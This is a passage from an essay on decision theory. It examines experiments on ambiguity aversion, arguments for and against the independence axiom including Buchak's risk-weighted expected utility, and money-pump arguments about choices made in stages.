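| Both | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |

Without a real coin, Raiffa's argument alone seems to have persuaded some students not to choose white. The share choosing white was more than twice as high among those who also heard the counterargument, a difference too large to be due to chance. Kuzmics and colleagues instead emphasise the rise from 45% with no video to 58% with both, and conclude that explanation makes ambiguity aversion more common when it is a coherent choice, but that rise could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that hearing both sides did not reduce ambiguity aversion, and that people who hear only Raiffa's side may give it up because they have no reply to his argument.

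When a real coin was available, only 23% of students bet on white after both videos, and 55% took the coin. From the gap between 58% and 23%, Kuzmics and colleagues estimate that up to 35% of students are coherently ambiguity averse. These students would choose known odds over a guess about the other box, but would accept the coin if somebody else guaranteed it. Of the participants in all the experiments on ambiguity, they are the best candidates for having a considered preference. However, the estimate compares two separate groups, and the researchers thought of the comparison only after seeing the data.

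The 23% who still preferred white are harder to explain. The reply about timing doesn't justify their preference, because the toss came after the draw. Some may not have followed the explanation. Others may not have cared, since one percentage point in the chance of winning $10 is worth ten cents and white was the simpler bet. In a questionnaire, 17% of the students without the coin option said that the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those with it.

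Earlier experiments that offered a similar hedge without explaining it had mixed results. Kuzmics and colleagues cite three in which very few people took the hedge and more people chose a worse option. In a fourth, about half the subjects preferred known odds when there was no randomisation, but only 25% to 29% did when there was. In most of these experiments, people also didn't care whether the coin flip came before or after the draw. This is evidence that the reply doesn't describe what people have in mind, although they could still adopt it as a reason when they hear it.

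### An urn that can only be better

Another experiment gives people a reason to choose the unknown urn that has nothing to do with the sure-thing principle. In the problem that Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus studied in 2022, a person picks an urn, and two balls are drawn from it independently. The person wins if the colours match. One urn is half red and half black, and the other has an unknown mixture of two colours. If a share p of the balls is one colour, the chance of a match is

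p² + (1 − p)².

A bet that two balls drawn with replacement will match in colour has a 50% chance of winning when the urn holds equal numbers of two colours, and a higher chance for any other mixture. With a 70–30 split, for example, the chance is 58%. The unknown urn therefore can't be worse than the known 50–50 urn, yet many people avoid it.

In this experiment, no one who wants a better chance of winning has a reason to avoid the unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus gave some subjects extra problems meant to teach them why. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, subjects seemed to grasp the mechanism but didn't apply it when they returned to the original choice. An unchanged answer here is therefore weak evidence of a considered preference. Some people probably avoid the unknown urn out of habit. Camerer and Weber mention the suggestion that people learn not to bet when others may know more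 than they do, which is usually sensible, and then follow the same rule in a laboratory, where it serves no purpose.

Some of what looks like ambiguity aversion may also be aversion to lotteries with two stages. Frank Yates and Lisa Zukowski compared an urn holding five red and five blue chips with one in which every number of red chips from 0 to 10 was equally likely. The chance of drawing red is one half in both, and all the probabilities are known. Subjects would still pay about 20% of a bet's expected value to use the first urn. They liked a third urn, with unknown contents, least, so aversion to two stages isn't the whole explanation.

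### Rigged urns and onlookers

A person who avoids the unknown urn may think the experimenter has cheated. If she believes that red balls will be scarce when she bets on red and black balls will be scarce when she bets on black, she should choose the known urn both times. That doesn't violate the axioms, since she thinks the urn's contents depend on her bet. Ellsberg recognised that subjects might wonder about tricks. He observed that they were usually indifferent between the two colours in the unknown urn. This suggests that they didn't suspect a shortage of a particular colour, but they could still have feared a shortage of whichever colour they picked.

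Curley, Yates and Abrams tested directly whether suspicion explains ambiguity aversion, and found the aversion even among people who thought it impossible for the urn to be rigged against them. Raiffa's coin is a further test, because a toss made after the draw gives an even chance however the experimenter filled the box. Suspicious students in California should therefore have taken the coin, so suspicion of the box can't explain why some still bet on white. Suspicion could have contributed to the bets on white in the groups that had no coin.

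Fear of looking foolish has more support. In the same 1986 study, subjects preferred known odds more strongly when the experimenters would play out the bet and reveal the urn's contents in front of other subjects. Learning the contents afterwards made no difference on its own, so embarrassment seems to matter more than private regret. The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed a related explanation in 1991. They found that people who knew a lot about football preferred betting on football to betting on a chance device whose probability of winning matched their own estimate for the football bet, while people who knew little preferred the device. They suggested that people who know a subject can take credit for winning a bet on it, while those who don't can only be blamed for losing.

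These results show that an audience makes the aversion stronger, but it might persist in private, and the California students made their bets on separate computers. If a person chooses known odds to avoid embarrassment, explaining the sure-thing principle gives her no reason to change, because the explanation treats every loss as $0, however embarrassing it is.

Kuzmics and colleagues summarise several studies of group discussion and observation by peers, including work by Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin in 2013 and by Steffen Keck, Enrico Diecidue and David Budescu in 2014. On the whole, people in these studies moved towards treating known and unknown odds alike, which is hard to reconcile with the 1986 finding about onlookers. Discussion may explain the difference, since it lets people hear reasons as well as be seen. But some people may only have wanted to agree with the group,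 as may also have happened in Moskowitz's experiment on the Allais problem.

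## Are there good reasons to violate the independence axiom?

Experiments can show that some people keep their choices after hearing the case for independence, but whether those people are right depends on the arguments for and against the axiom. In a 2015 review also titled *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Rachael Briggs lists three responses to Allais's problem: reject expected utility theory, call the popular choices irrational, or redescribe the situation so that the choices fit the theory.

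### Only one outcome will occur

Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that the prizes in a lottery exclude one another. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A lottery produces exactly one of its outcomes.
2. The value of that outcome does not depend on what would have happened otherwise.
3. The value of a lottery is a sum in which each outcome contributes separately, according to how good it is and how likely it is.

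If all three are true, a prize that two lotteries share at the same probability adds the same amount to each, so replacing it with another shared prize can't reverse anyone's preference.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is plausible as long as the description of an outcome includes everything the person cares about, such as any disappointment they would feel. But the third doesn't follow from the other two. Even if ticket 50 is worth the same whatever the other tickets pay, the person still has to decide, before the draw, how much the bad tickets should count against the good ones. Expected utility theory counts each ticket equally. Ahmed says in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that the theory has "global neutrality" built into it.

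Expected utility is a theory of single decisions, as Wakker, Timmermans and colleagues (1998) point out in *The Status of Preference Axioms in Expected Utility*. The obvious defence of equal counting, that good and bad luck average out over many gambles, therefore doesn't apply to a choice that comes only once. If a person faces the same gamble many times and cares only about the total, the law of large numbers favours the highest average payoff each time, and most rival theories agree. Wakker and colleagues nevertheless think that expected utility should be the basis for medical decisions.

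Opponents of the third premise say that a lottery can have valuable features that none of its outcomes have. For example, option 1A guarantees 100 million francs. Someone who wins 100 million from 1B ends up with the same money but never had that guarantee. Equality is likewise a feature of a whole population, not of any single member. A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that argues for dropping the axiom, credits this comparison to the philosopher Lara Buchak. If it is reasonable to care about how welfare is distributed among people, it may also be reasonable to care about how it is distributed across the ways one's own life could go.

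The comparison fails at the point in dispute, because all the members of a population exist, but only one outcome of a lottery will occur. A defender of the axiom can say that nobody receives a guarantee, only a prize. An opponent can answer that the person has to choose while several prizes are still possible, and that the value of any one prize doesn't settle how much to worry about the worst of them. Both positions are consistent, and the first premise, which both sides accept, doesn't decide between them.

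The psychologist Duncan Luce doubted that Allais's problem bears on this question. In *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments* (Luce, 1990), he separates two assumptions. The first is that improving one part of a gamble improves the whole. The second is that a two-stage gamble is as good as a one-stage gamble with the same final chances. Researchers had found the Allais pattern only in one-stage gambles, and the few experiments that kept the two stages visible supported the first assumption. Luce concluded that people may not see that the two forms are equivalent. That may be true of many subjects, but it doesn't explain the choices of people who accept the equivalence and still want the guarantee.

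### A theory that gives more weight to the worst outcomes

Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers such people a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. Expected utility theory describes a person by their utilities and probabilities. Buchak adds their attitude to risk, which is how much weight they give to the worse possibilities compared with the better ones.

The calculation starts from the worst prize and adds each possible improvement. If the prizes run from x₁, the worst, to xₙ, the best, the value of the lottery is

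u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk function r turns each of these probabilities into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, so the person is cautious.

Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015) describes a woman called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Suppose her utilities in Allais's problem are 0 for nothing, 0.6 for 100 million and 1 for 500 million.

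| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 1B | 0.99² × 0.6 + 0.10² × 0.4 | 0.592 |
| 2A | 0.11² × 0.6 | 0.0073 |
| 2B | 0.10² × 1 | 0.0100 |

Rhoda chooses 1A and 2B, which is the Allais pattern. With the same utilities, expected utility theory would have her choose 1B and 2B.

Her attitude to risk is the same in both choices, but the effect of one percentage point differs. Raising the chance of at least 100 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. She gives up the first increase by taking 1B and the second by taking 2B.

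The theory allows the pattern but doesn't require it. If r(p) = p², the pattern appears only when the utility of 100 million lies between about 0.33 and 0.83. Below that range the person chooses 1B and 2B, and above it 1A and 2A. No utility produces the reverse pattern. Ellsberg's pattern is also impossible, because Rhoda has a definite probability for each colour and always prefers the bet that is more likely to win. So under the theory, one kind of violation is rational and others are not. The theory also satisfies Allais's definition of rationality, since it orders the lotteries, uses the stated probabilities and respects first-order stochastic dominance.

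Squaring the probabilities is only an example, and it can't account for everything that people do. It never produces the common ratio effect. Dividing both chances of winning by four divides both weights by sixteen, so the preference stays the same. Other risk functions can produce it, and one of them fits both Savage's first answers, 1A and 2B, and his preference for the outright gift. Let r(p) = (e²ᵖ − 1)/(e² − 1), and let the smaller prize have a utility of 0.85:

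| Comparison | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | 0.850 | 0.836 |
| 2A and 2B | 0.0327 | 0.0347 |
| Gift and ten chances in eleven | 0.850 | 0.808 |

All three of Savage's preferences fit. If Buchak's theory is an acceptable account of rationality, he had no inconsistency to repair.

Buchak's reason for the Allais pattern is that only one option in the first choice has a high minimum, while in the second choice both can leave the person with nothing, so the person may as well try for the larger prize. *On The Independence Axiom* defends the pattern with a flawed version of this reasoning. It compares the shared part of two lotteries to a safety net, so that a person with a large net can gamble on the rest, and a person without one should be careful. One reader replied that Allais's subjects do the opposite, playing safe when the other 89 tickets pay a fortune and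 gambling when those tickets pay nothing. Another pointed out that a prize on ticket 50 doesn't help someone who draws ticket 1. Buchak's reason avoids both problems.

### Objections to Buchak's theory

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object to Buchak's theory on the grounds that nobody is offered a guaranteed outcome. Even a million dollars is a gamble, since its owner may fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit. Savage had said much the same about cash prizes. This uncertainty causes no problem for expected utility theory, which can replace a gamble inside a larger gamble with a single number. In Buchak's theory, the value of the inner gamble depends on the rest of the larger one, so the calculation has to use final outcomes.

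Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives. They centred the curves at 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million. When the curves had a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form pˣ produced the Allais pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 produced it. But with curves this narrow, the person would have to be almost completely certain that life with the million will turn out better than life without it.

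Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, gives two answers. The first is that the curve for a million dollars should be lopsided, with a long, thin tail of bad outcomes, because the money makes the worst lives much less likely. If the curves are lopsided and the utilities of $1 million and $5 million are closer together, r(p) = p² produces the pattern at a spread of up to 0.17. Buchak admits that these assumptions are speculative. The second answer is that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value, as they are supposed to, and that the pattern also appears when the prizes are health outcomes or grades. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, find technical and philosophical problems with both answers.

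Even if the second answer is right that caring about guarantees is perfectly rational, an actual person who takes 1A for its guarantee could be making a mistake about money. Buchak allows that people facing real money perhaps ought to treat it as a gamble, in which case their reasoning is sound but they have misapplied it.

The philosopher James Joyce offers a less flattering explanation of the pattern. People feel losses more than gains, and the wording of a problem affects what they count as a loss. People offered a certain million start to think of it as theirs, so winning nothing feels like losing it. Joyce and Buchak agree that these tendencies are irrational, and Buchak doesn't deny that they could produce the Allais pattern. There isn't much evidence about which reasons actually move people. In 2003 Adam Oliver gave 38 people a health version of the problem. Fourteen showed the pattern,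 and seven of them explained both choices. By Buchak's count, two gave reasons like hers, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three mixed them.

MacCrimmon's executives provide some more. In one of his experiments, according to Buchak, 40% of subjects made the Allais choices but 80% preferred the prepared answer that defended them. In another, about 40% made the choices and 50% preferred the answer. So some people found the reasoning attractive without having acted on it. (Buchak describes the opposing answer as a defence of 1A and 2A. Mongin, whose account the third section followed, describes it as a defence of 1B and 2B. If Buchak is right, cautious executives did have an answer that suited them, and one criticism of the experiment fails.)

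Richard Pettigrew makes a different argument against the theory. He treats the value a person gives an option as an estimate of what it will turn out to be worth. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A winning bet pays 100 units of utility, a losing bet pays nothing, and not betting pays 50. An expected utility maximiser values all three options at 50, while Rhoda values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other nothing. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 6,250 for Rhoda, so her estimates are worse in either case.

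This result depends on squaring the errors, which makes one large error worse than two moderate ones. If we add up the sizes of the errors instead, both people score 100. The argument also shows only that Rhoda's list of estimates, taken together, is worse. Buchak stresses that it doesn't show her choosing an option that is worse however the coin lands. Someone who cares about the minimum can also deny that 25 is an estimate. It is what the bet is worth to Rhoda before the toss, and she knows that the bet will pay either 100 or nothing.

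Briggs points out that Rhoda can't work out what one part of a plan is worth and reuse the answer elsewhere, because that part's worth depends on the rest of the plan. Buchak accepts this practical difficulty as a real drawback of the theory. It makes decisions harder, but it doesn't show that they are irrational. Briggs and Joyce also argue that people like Rhoda go wrong over a series of choices, an argument the next section examines.

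### Changing what counts as an outcome

The remaining response keeps both the axiom and the choices. Elliott Thornley, commenting on the LessWrong post, argues that a person who wins nothing after turning down a certain fortune feels an extra disappointment. Winning nothing in 1B is then a different outcome from winning nothing in 2A or 2B, so the two choices no longer differ only in a shared prize, and the Allais pattern violates no axiom.

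How much disappointment does this take? Let plain nothing have a utility of 0, 500 million a utility of 1, and the disappointing version a utility of −d. If v is the utility of 100 million, the person prefers 1A when

v > 0.10 + 0.89v − 0.01d,

which simplifies to d > 10 − 11v. If v is 0.9, the disappointment only has to exceed a tenth of the difference between nothing and 500 million. If v is 0.6, it has to be more than 3.4 times that whole difference. The explanation is therefore believable for someone who was almost indifferent to begin with, and much less so for someone like Rhoda.

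The LessWrong post argues that this move makes independence unfalsifiable. If any feeling or circumstance can be part of an outcome's description, no choices can violate the axiom, so the axiom can't be used to show that anyone's choices are irrational. Buchak similarly argues that without limits on how finely to divide outcomes or what utilities to give them, the same choices will fit many different utility functions and any probabilities.

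The same problem arises for transitivity. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome imagines a man named Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences seem intransitive. Maurice can reply, though, that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. If every such difference counts, nobody can violate transitivity.

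Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Maurice is consistent then depends on whether it is reasonable to mind cowardice. Someone with no reason to care which day he wins $100 could not excuse his choices by distinguishing between winning it on a Tuesday and winning it on a Wednesday.

The rule gives the axiom some content again, but somebody has to judge which preferences are rational before applying it. A person who thinks rationality is only a matter of consistency therefore can't use the rule.

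In Allais's problem, the rule fully protects independence only if any good reason for the pattern must be based on a difference between outcomes. On that assumption, if it is rational to mind having passed up a fortune, the outcomes differ and the pattern breaks no axiom; otherwise, the pattern is irrational. But Rhoda's reason is that 1A has a high minimum, which is a difference between lotteries. She may be quite sure that winning nothing would be equally bad in both cases. To dismiss her reason, a defender of independence has to rely on the third premise of the original argument, which is the one in dispute.

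Pettigrew tries to redescribe Rhoda as well, in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) and a later article. His method combines each prize with the lottery it comes from and includes her attitude to risk in the utility of the combination. In 1B, the 10% chance of 500 million has a weight of only 0.01, so the method multiplies that prize's utility by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The expected utility is then 0.592, as before, so Rhoda counts as an expected utility maximiser under the new description.

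Buchak concedes that this answers an earlier objection of hers, that no such method could be consistent. But she finds another flaw, which Allais's option 1B can illustrate. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so subtracting 1 from all of Rhoda's utilities should change nothing:

| Prize in 1B | Utility | Redescribed | Utility minus 1 | Redescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.99 |
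| 100 million | 0.6 | 0.654 | −0.4 | −0.436 |
| 500 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first scale, getting 500 million from 1B is worse than getting 100 million from it, but on the second it is better. Both scales represent the same choices, so the new utilities can't measure how much Rhoda wants each result. The method shows that a formula of the right shape exists, but it doesn't give Rhoda a reason she would recognise as her own.

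### A reason to violate, or no reason to change?

An argument that people may rationally violate the axiom doesn't necessarily give them a reason to do so. Buchak's theory permits any risk function within broad limits, including r(p) = p, so it counts Savage's final choices as rational too. The theory thus supports Allais's weak conclusion, that a rational person *may* depart from expected utility theory. It gives no reason to choose 1A and 2B to someone who has no particular concern for the worst case.

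Wakker and colleagues distinguish three sources of departures from expected utility theory: normative reasons, psychological ones such as regret or the wording of a problem, and the effort of calculating. Only the normative reasons count against the axiom. When the stakes are 25 cents, it may be sensible for a subject to leave a conflict alone because working it out is too much trouble, but that doesn't mean the subject has found anything wrong with independence.

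Buchak argues that people keep the Allais pattern after hearing the case against it but don't persist in circular preferences, and she takes this as a reason to count concern for the worst case as rational. Later experiments make that contrast less clear. In Osnabrück, only about half of those who began with the Allais pattern kept it after reading Savage's argument. In Bonn, nobody who saw the plain display corrected a circular preference.

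A better sign that someone has a reason for their choice is that they would choose differently if the reason no longer applied. Someone who takes 1A for its high minimum should lose interest in it if the worst prize in 1B rises from nothing to 90 million, and someone who takes it to avoid disappointment should lose interest if they will never learn what happened. One of Thornley's readers proposed a test of this kind, in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never finds out how much it received. This removes the disappointment but leaves the minimum unchanged. Another reader would still choose 1A and 2B, since the charity could do a lot with a guaranteed million. For much smaller prizes, $10 or $50 won by a friend, a commenter (apparently the same one) preferred 1B and 2B. Thornley knew of no study that had run the charity test.

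## Does violating the axiom lead to self-defeating plans?

Defenders of independence also have an argument that doesn't depend on anyone finding the axiom obvious. They turn the Allais problem into a decision in stages and argue that a person with the Allais pattern will pay to make a plan and then pay again to abandon it.

### Planning the gamble and wanting the prize

Suppose a woman faces a draw with an 89% chance of leaving her with nothing. Otherwise, she can choose between 100 million francs for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. Before the draw, planning to take the certain prize gives her an 11% chance of 100 million (option 2A), while planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of 500 million (option 2B). Her preferences follow the Allais pattern, so she plans to gamble.

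If she gets past the draw, she no longer faces the 89% chance of winning nothing. She now has the choice that Savage considered, whether to give up an outright gift for a chance at a larger prize. If she prefers the gift, as he did, she now wants the certain prize even though she had planned to take the risk.

A dealer can make money from her preferences. Say she starts with a contract for the certain prize. Before the draw, she pays him a small fee to change it to the gamble, because she prefers 2B to 2A. If she gets past the draw, she pays a second fee to change it back.

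| | Draw ends the matter (89%) | She gets past the draw (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first contract | Nothing | 100 million |
| Pays for both changes | Loses one fee | 100 million, less two fees |

She ends up worse off whatever happens. With the utilities and risk weights that fitted Savage's answers in the previous section, she would give up to about 0.2% of the utility difference between nothing and 500 million to make the first change, and up to about 4% to make the second.

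The argument needs three premises:

1. At each stage, she considers only what can still happen.
2. A two-stage lottery is as good as a one-stage lottery with the same final chances.
3. She decides afresh at each stage, whatever she planned.

Rejecting the second premise removes the conflict, as the first section explained. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) builds this premise into his definitions by treating every option as a probability distribution over final outcomes.

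Some people with the Allais pattern would still want the gamble after the draw. Buchak's Rhoda values the certain prize at 0.6 and the gamble at about 0.83, so she would carry out her plan. If the 89% chance pays 100 million instead of nothing, though, she plans to take the certain prize, which amounts to 1A, but then wants the gamble once she gets past the draw.

Gustafsson describes a scheme that catches both women. Applied to Allais's problem, it begins with the toss of a fair coin:

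| Coin | She holds | The dealer offers, for a fee |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2A | 2B |
| Tails | 1B | 1A |

Anyone with the Allais pattern accepts the offer however the coin lands. But before the toss, what she holds and what she will hold after trading give her the same 5% chance of 500 million, 50% chance of 100 million and 45% chance of nothing, so she pays for a trade that leaves her chances unchanged. If she foresees this, she will pay the dealer a smaller fee in advance not to make the offer.

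### Foreseeing the switch

The obvious defence is to think ahead. Decision theorists call a chooser "sophisticated" if she predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. In the first scheme, she knows she would change the contract back, so she doesn't pay to change it.

However, she still prefers 2B to 2A, and a dealer can exploit that. Suppose she starts with the gamble. The dealer offers to make it binding for a small fee. She knows that if she refuses and gets past the draw, he will offer her the certain prize instead, and she would accept it. Refusing now therefore amounts to choosing 2A. She prefers 2B minus the fee to 2A, so she pays, even though she could have had 2B for free by refusing both offers.

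She would also pay to avoid information. If she must choose before learning the result of the draw, she picks the gamble, which gives her 2B. If she hears the result first, she will take the certain prize, which gives her 2A. Because she prefers 2B, she would pay not to hear the result, even though it is free, true and relevant to her choice. Someone who follows expected utility theory would never pay to avoid information that affects only her decision.

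Paying to restrict one's own choices isn't always foolish. A man who gives his car keys to a friend before a party is acting sensibly, because he expects alcohol to impair his judgement. The woman expects to be just as clear-headed after the draw as before it, with the same tastes and no surprises, yet she still has to pay to stop herself from abandoning her plan. Buchak thinks sophisticated choice can vindicate how people like Rhoda choose over time, and Briggs denies it. Gustafsson accepts that paying the fee seems rational given the woman's preferences, but criticises the preferences that make it necessary.

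Older money pumps often relied on the assumption that a person would keep trusting her future rationality even after she had chosen irrationally. The scheme with the binding gamble doesn't require this assumption, because it ends as soon as she pays.

### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which a person carries out her plan even though she would choose differently if she had never made it. A resolute woman who gets past the draw still gambles, even though she could take 100 million instead. She therefore gets 2B without paying for it, and no dealer can profit from her.

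It is hard to explain what she wants at that moment. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and objects to each. On the simplest account, she prefers the certain prize but takes the gamble because she planned to. If her preferences already include everything she cares about, she is acting against her own judgement. McClennen's defenders can reply that a person who keeps to such plans does better than one who can't. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that after the draw she can have the certain prize, which she prefers.

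On another account, making the plan changes her preferences, so she wants the gamble when the time comes. The dealer then can't exploit her, but if she needs new preferences to escape him, something seems to have been wrong with the old ones. On a third account, making the plan removes her ability to take the certain prize. It is hard to believe that a decision alone could do this, and if she has some way to bind herself, it is an extra option that the dealer can include in his scheme and charge her for.

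She could also care about keeping to plans. One version of this idea makes steadfastness a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on, but Gustafsson argues that anything that moves her belongs in her ordinary preferences. She would then prefer "the gamble, as planned" to "the certain prize, by breaking my plan". He thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the reasons for the plan no longer apply and her past decision is like money already spent. (The sixth account tells her to keep to a plan only when she doesn't prefer to abandon it, which is no help here.)

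Gustafsson's objection to caring about plans restricts what a person may reasonably care about, instead of showing that she is inconsistent. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Someone who values being a person who carries out her plans may not see why that is less legitimate than valuing money. The argument from self-defeating plans was supposed to avoid disputes about what is worth caring about, but against a resolute person like her, it depends on a disputed claim about exactly that.

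### Counting risks that are over

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the first premise instead. He argues that a person who doesn't follow expected utility theory has no reason to treat a risk she has survived as if it had never existed, because she has borne that risk and it can still affect what she prefers.

After the draw, she therefore evaluates each option as part of the whole lottery she has been through. Taking the certain prize completes 2A and taking the gamble completes 2B, so she prefers the gamble, as she did at the start. Unlike the first kind of resolute chooser, she doesn't act against her preference. She can also answer Savage, because on Machina's view she doesn't have to make the same choice when the certain prize is offered as a gift as when it is offered after she has survived an 89% chance of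 nothing.

The drawback is that events that can no longer happen determine what she does. A second woman with the same tastes, given the choice between 100 million and the gamble as a gift with no draw beforehand, would take the money. The first woman gambles, although they have the same prospects. The first woman also has to decide how far back to look. If she should count the draw she survived this morning, perhaps she should also count the risky investment she survived ten years ago, and then nobody can say what she prefers now without knowing her life history.

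### Which axiom to give up

The economist Peter Hammond turned the argument from stages into a theorem. He assumed that behaviour depends only on its consequences, that people choose at a later stage as they would if the decision began there, and that the theory applies to every finite decision tree. From these assumptions he derived a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that obeys independence. McClennen and Machina can accept the proof but reject its assumptions, since each denies that people should always treat a later choice as a fresh one. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises Hammond's version and replaces it with an argument from sure losses, which she thinks serves his purpose better.

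Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, concluded instead that if part of expected utility theory is given up, it should be the requirement that people can rank all their options. He favoured the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, in which a person may have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good.

His argument relies on a substitution principle, which Rabinowicz (1995) explains: an acceptable plan should remain acceptable if we replace an option in it with another that the person finds equally good at that stage. A sophisticated chooser who violates independence breaks this rule. The figures fitted to Savage's answers show how. After the draw, the gamble is worth 0.808 to the woman, so a certain prize with a utility of 0.808 is exactly as good. Before the draw, the plans compare as follows:

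| Plan if she gets past the draw | Value before the draw |
|---|---|
| Take the gamble | 0.0347 |
| Take 100 million | 0.0327 |
| Take the certain prize that is as good as the gamble | 0.0311 |

Replacing the gamble with its equal moves the plan from first place to last. Under Levi's theory, a person with a gap in her preferences doesn't regard the two options as equal, so she has no reason to treat them as interchangeable.

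But the substitution principle looks a lot like independence, as opponents pointed out. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the principle. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), Rabinowicz continued a dispute with him over whether the proof was valid and what it means for preferences to stay stable throughout a decision. Steele thinks the real issue is how to predict a person's future choice between branches they find equally good, and that the argument is much more persuasive on this reading, though one can still resist it.

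Gustafsson rejects the contrast because he thinks a dealer can exploit gaps in preferences too. Suppose someone has no preference between a trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, even if one of them costs slightly more. She might swap Austin for Boston, then pay a little to swap back, without ever taking an option she likes less than the one she gives up. A cautious person can avoid this simple scheme, so Gustafsson constructs a longer one.

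Even so, giving up complete preferences seems less damaging. Someone with gaps in her preferences can avoid self-defeat by keeping to her plan whenever she doesn't prefer to abandon it, which is the sixth kind of resolute choice. This never requires her to act against a preference, whereas the woman with the Allais pattern has to act against one, change it, or let her plans or past risks affect her choice. Gustafsson replies that if neither option is better, it is hard to see why abandoning the plan would be irrational. But she can avoid self-defeat as long as she is permitted to keep to the plan, even if she is also permitted to abandon it, and keeping to it is consistent with her preferences.

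### The same trap for unknown odds

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the argument to Ellsberg's problems. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on heads in a fair coin toss than on drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion, and would also rather bet on tails than on black.

Now suppose he will learn only whether the results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, heads and red win together, and so do tails and black, so he has no reason to prefer the coin. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails exactly when red does. He can't then prefer both heads to red and tails to black, because that would mean preferring heads to tails and tails to heads.

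So at least one of his original preferences is certain to disappear or reverse, whatever he learns. He will now pay to hold a bet that he knows he will soon not want to pay for. The proof assumes that his preferences are complete and transitive, and that once he learns something, he ignores the possibilities it rules out. It doesn't assume the sure-thing principle, which ambiguity-averse people typically reject. He can still use Machina's approach, which lets ruled-out possibilities affect his preferences.

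### What a person could learn from the argument

People judge a principle when they look at Savage's table of tickets. In the staged problem, they consider what their preferences would make them do. A woman who sees no appeal in the sure-thing principle may still dislike discovering that she would pay a dealer and get nothing in return.

She might answer that she will never meet such a dealer. Gustafsson makes the dealer's schemes count against her preferences in ordinary life with a strong assumption, that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force a person to behave irrationally in some possible situation. She could reasonably find the pattern harmless in a one-off choice and still take care when a decision comes in stages. One could also reasonably see the fees as a symptom of a deeper conflict, since even without a dealer she makes plans that she doesn't want to carry out.

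If the argument convinces her, she still has to decide whether to keep 1A or 2B. If it doesn't, it helps her explain why. She might say "I count the risks I have survived" or "I keep to my plans", and an experimenter could test either position with further problems. The results would be better evidence of an intentional violation than an unchanged answer is.

### How people choose after the first draw

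In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) gave 377 people at the University of Nottingham a staged version of the common ratio problem, which has the same structure as the staged Allais problem. People chose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away, and the others first had to survive one or six draws, with a 25% chance overall of getting through. Each person made only this one choice for real money.

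| Before the choice | People who reached it | Took the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No draw | 48 | 56% |
| One draw | 50 | 48% |
| Six draws | 46 | 52% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce. Under Machina's approach, survivors would see the choice as a 25% chance of £8 against a 20% chance of £14. On two similar pairs of hypothetical questions, about 88% of the subjects took the riskier option when the chances were low, compared with about 53% when the safer option was certain. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of past risks, but a rise to anything like 88% would have been clear. Only four of the 144 people who reached the choice mentioned what had happened earlier when they explained their decision.

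Most of these subjects violated independence in the usual direction in the questionnaire, yet past risks had no detectable effect on their paid choices. They seem to have both traits that the dealer needs. But nobody asked them to make a plan first, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have abandoned one.

*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) found that people chose differently when they committed themselves before the first draw than when they chose after it. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso) found that preferences depended on when the uncertainty was resolved. But such behaviour is only loosely linked to violating independence. In *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), more than a quarter of subjects satisfied independence in ordinary lotteries but broke two of the principles for choosing in stages.

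These experiments measured people's behavior without testing whether they would defend it. The Cornell students who compared versions of a retirement plan came closer to judging the premises. Reflection reduced most of their conflicts, but not those involving a guaranteed income they had turned down. Some of them may have treated that income much as Machina treats a risk already survived.

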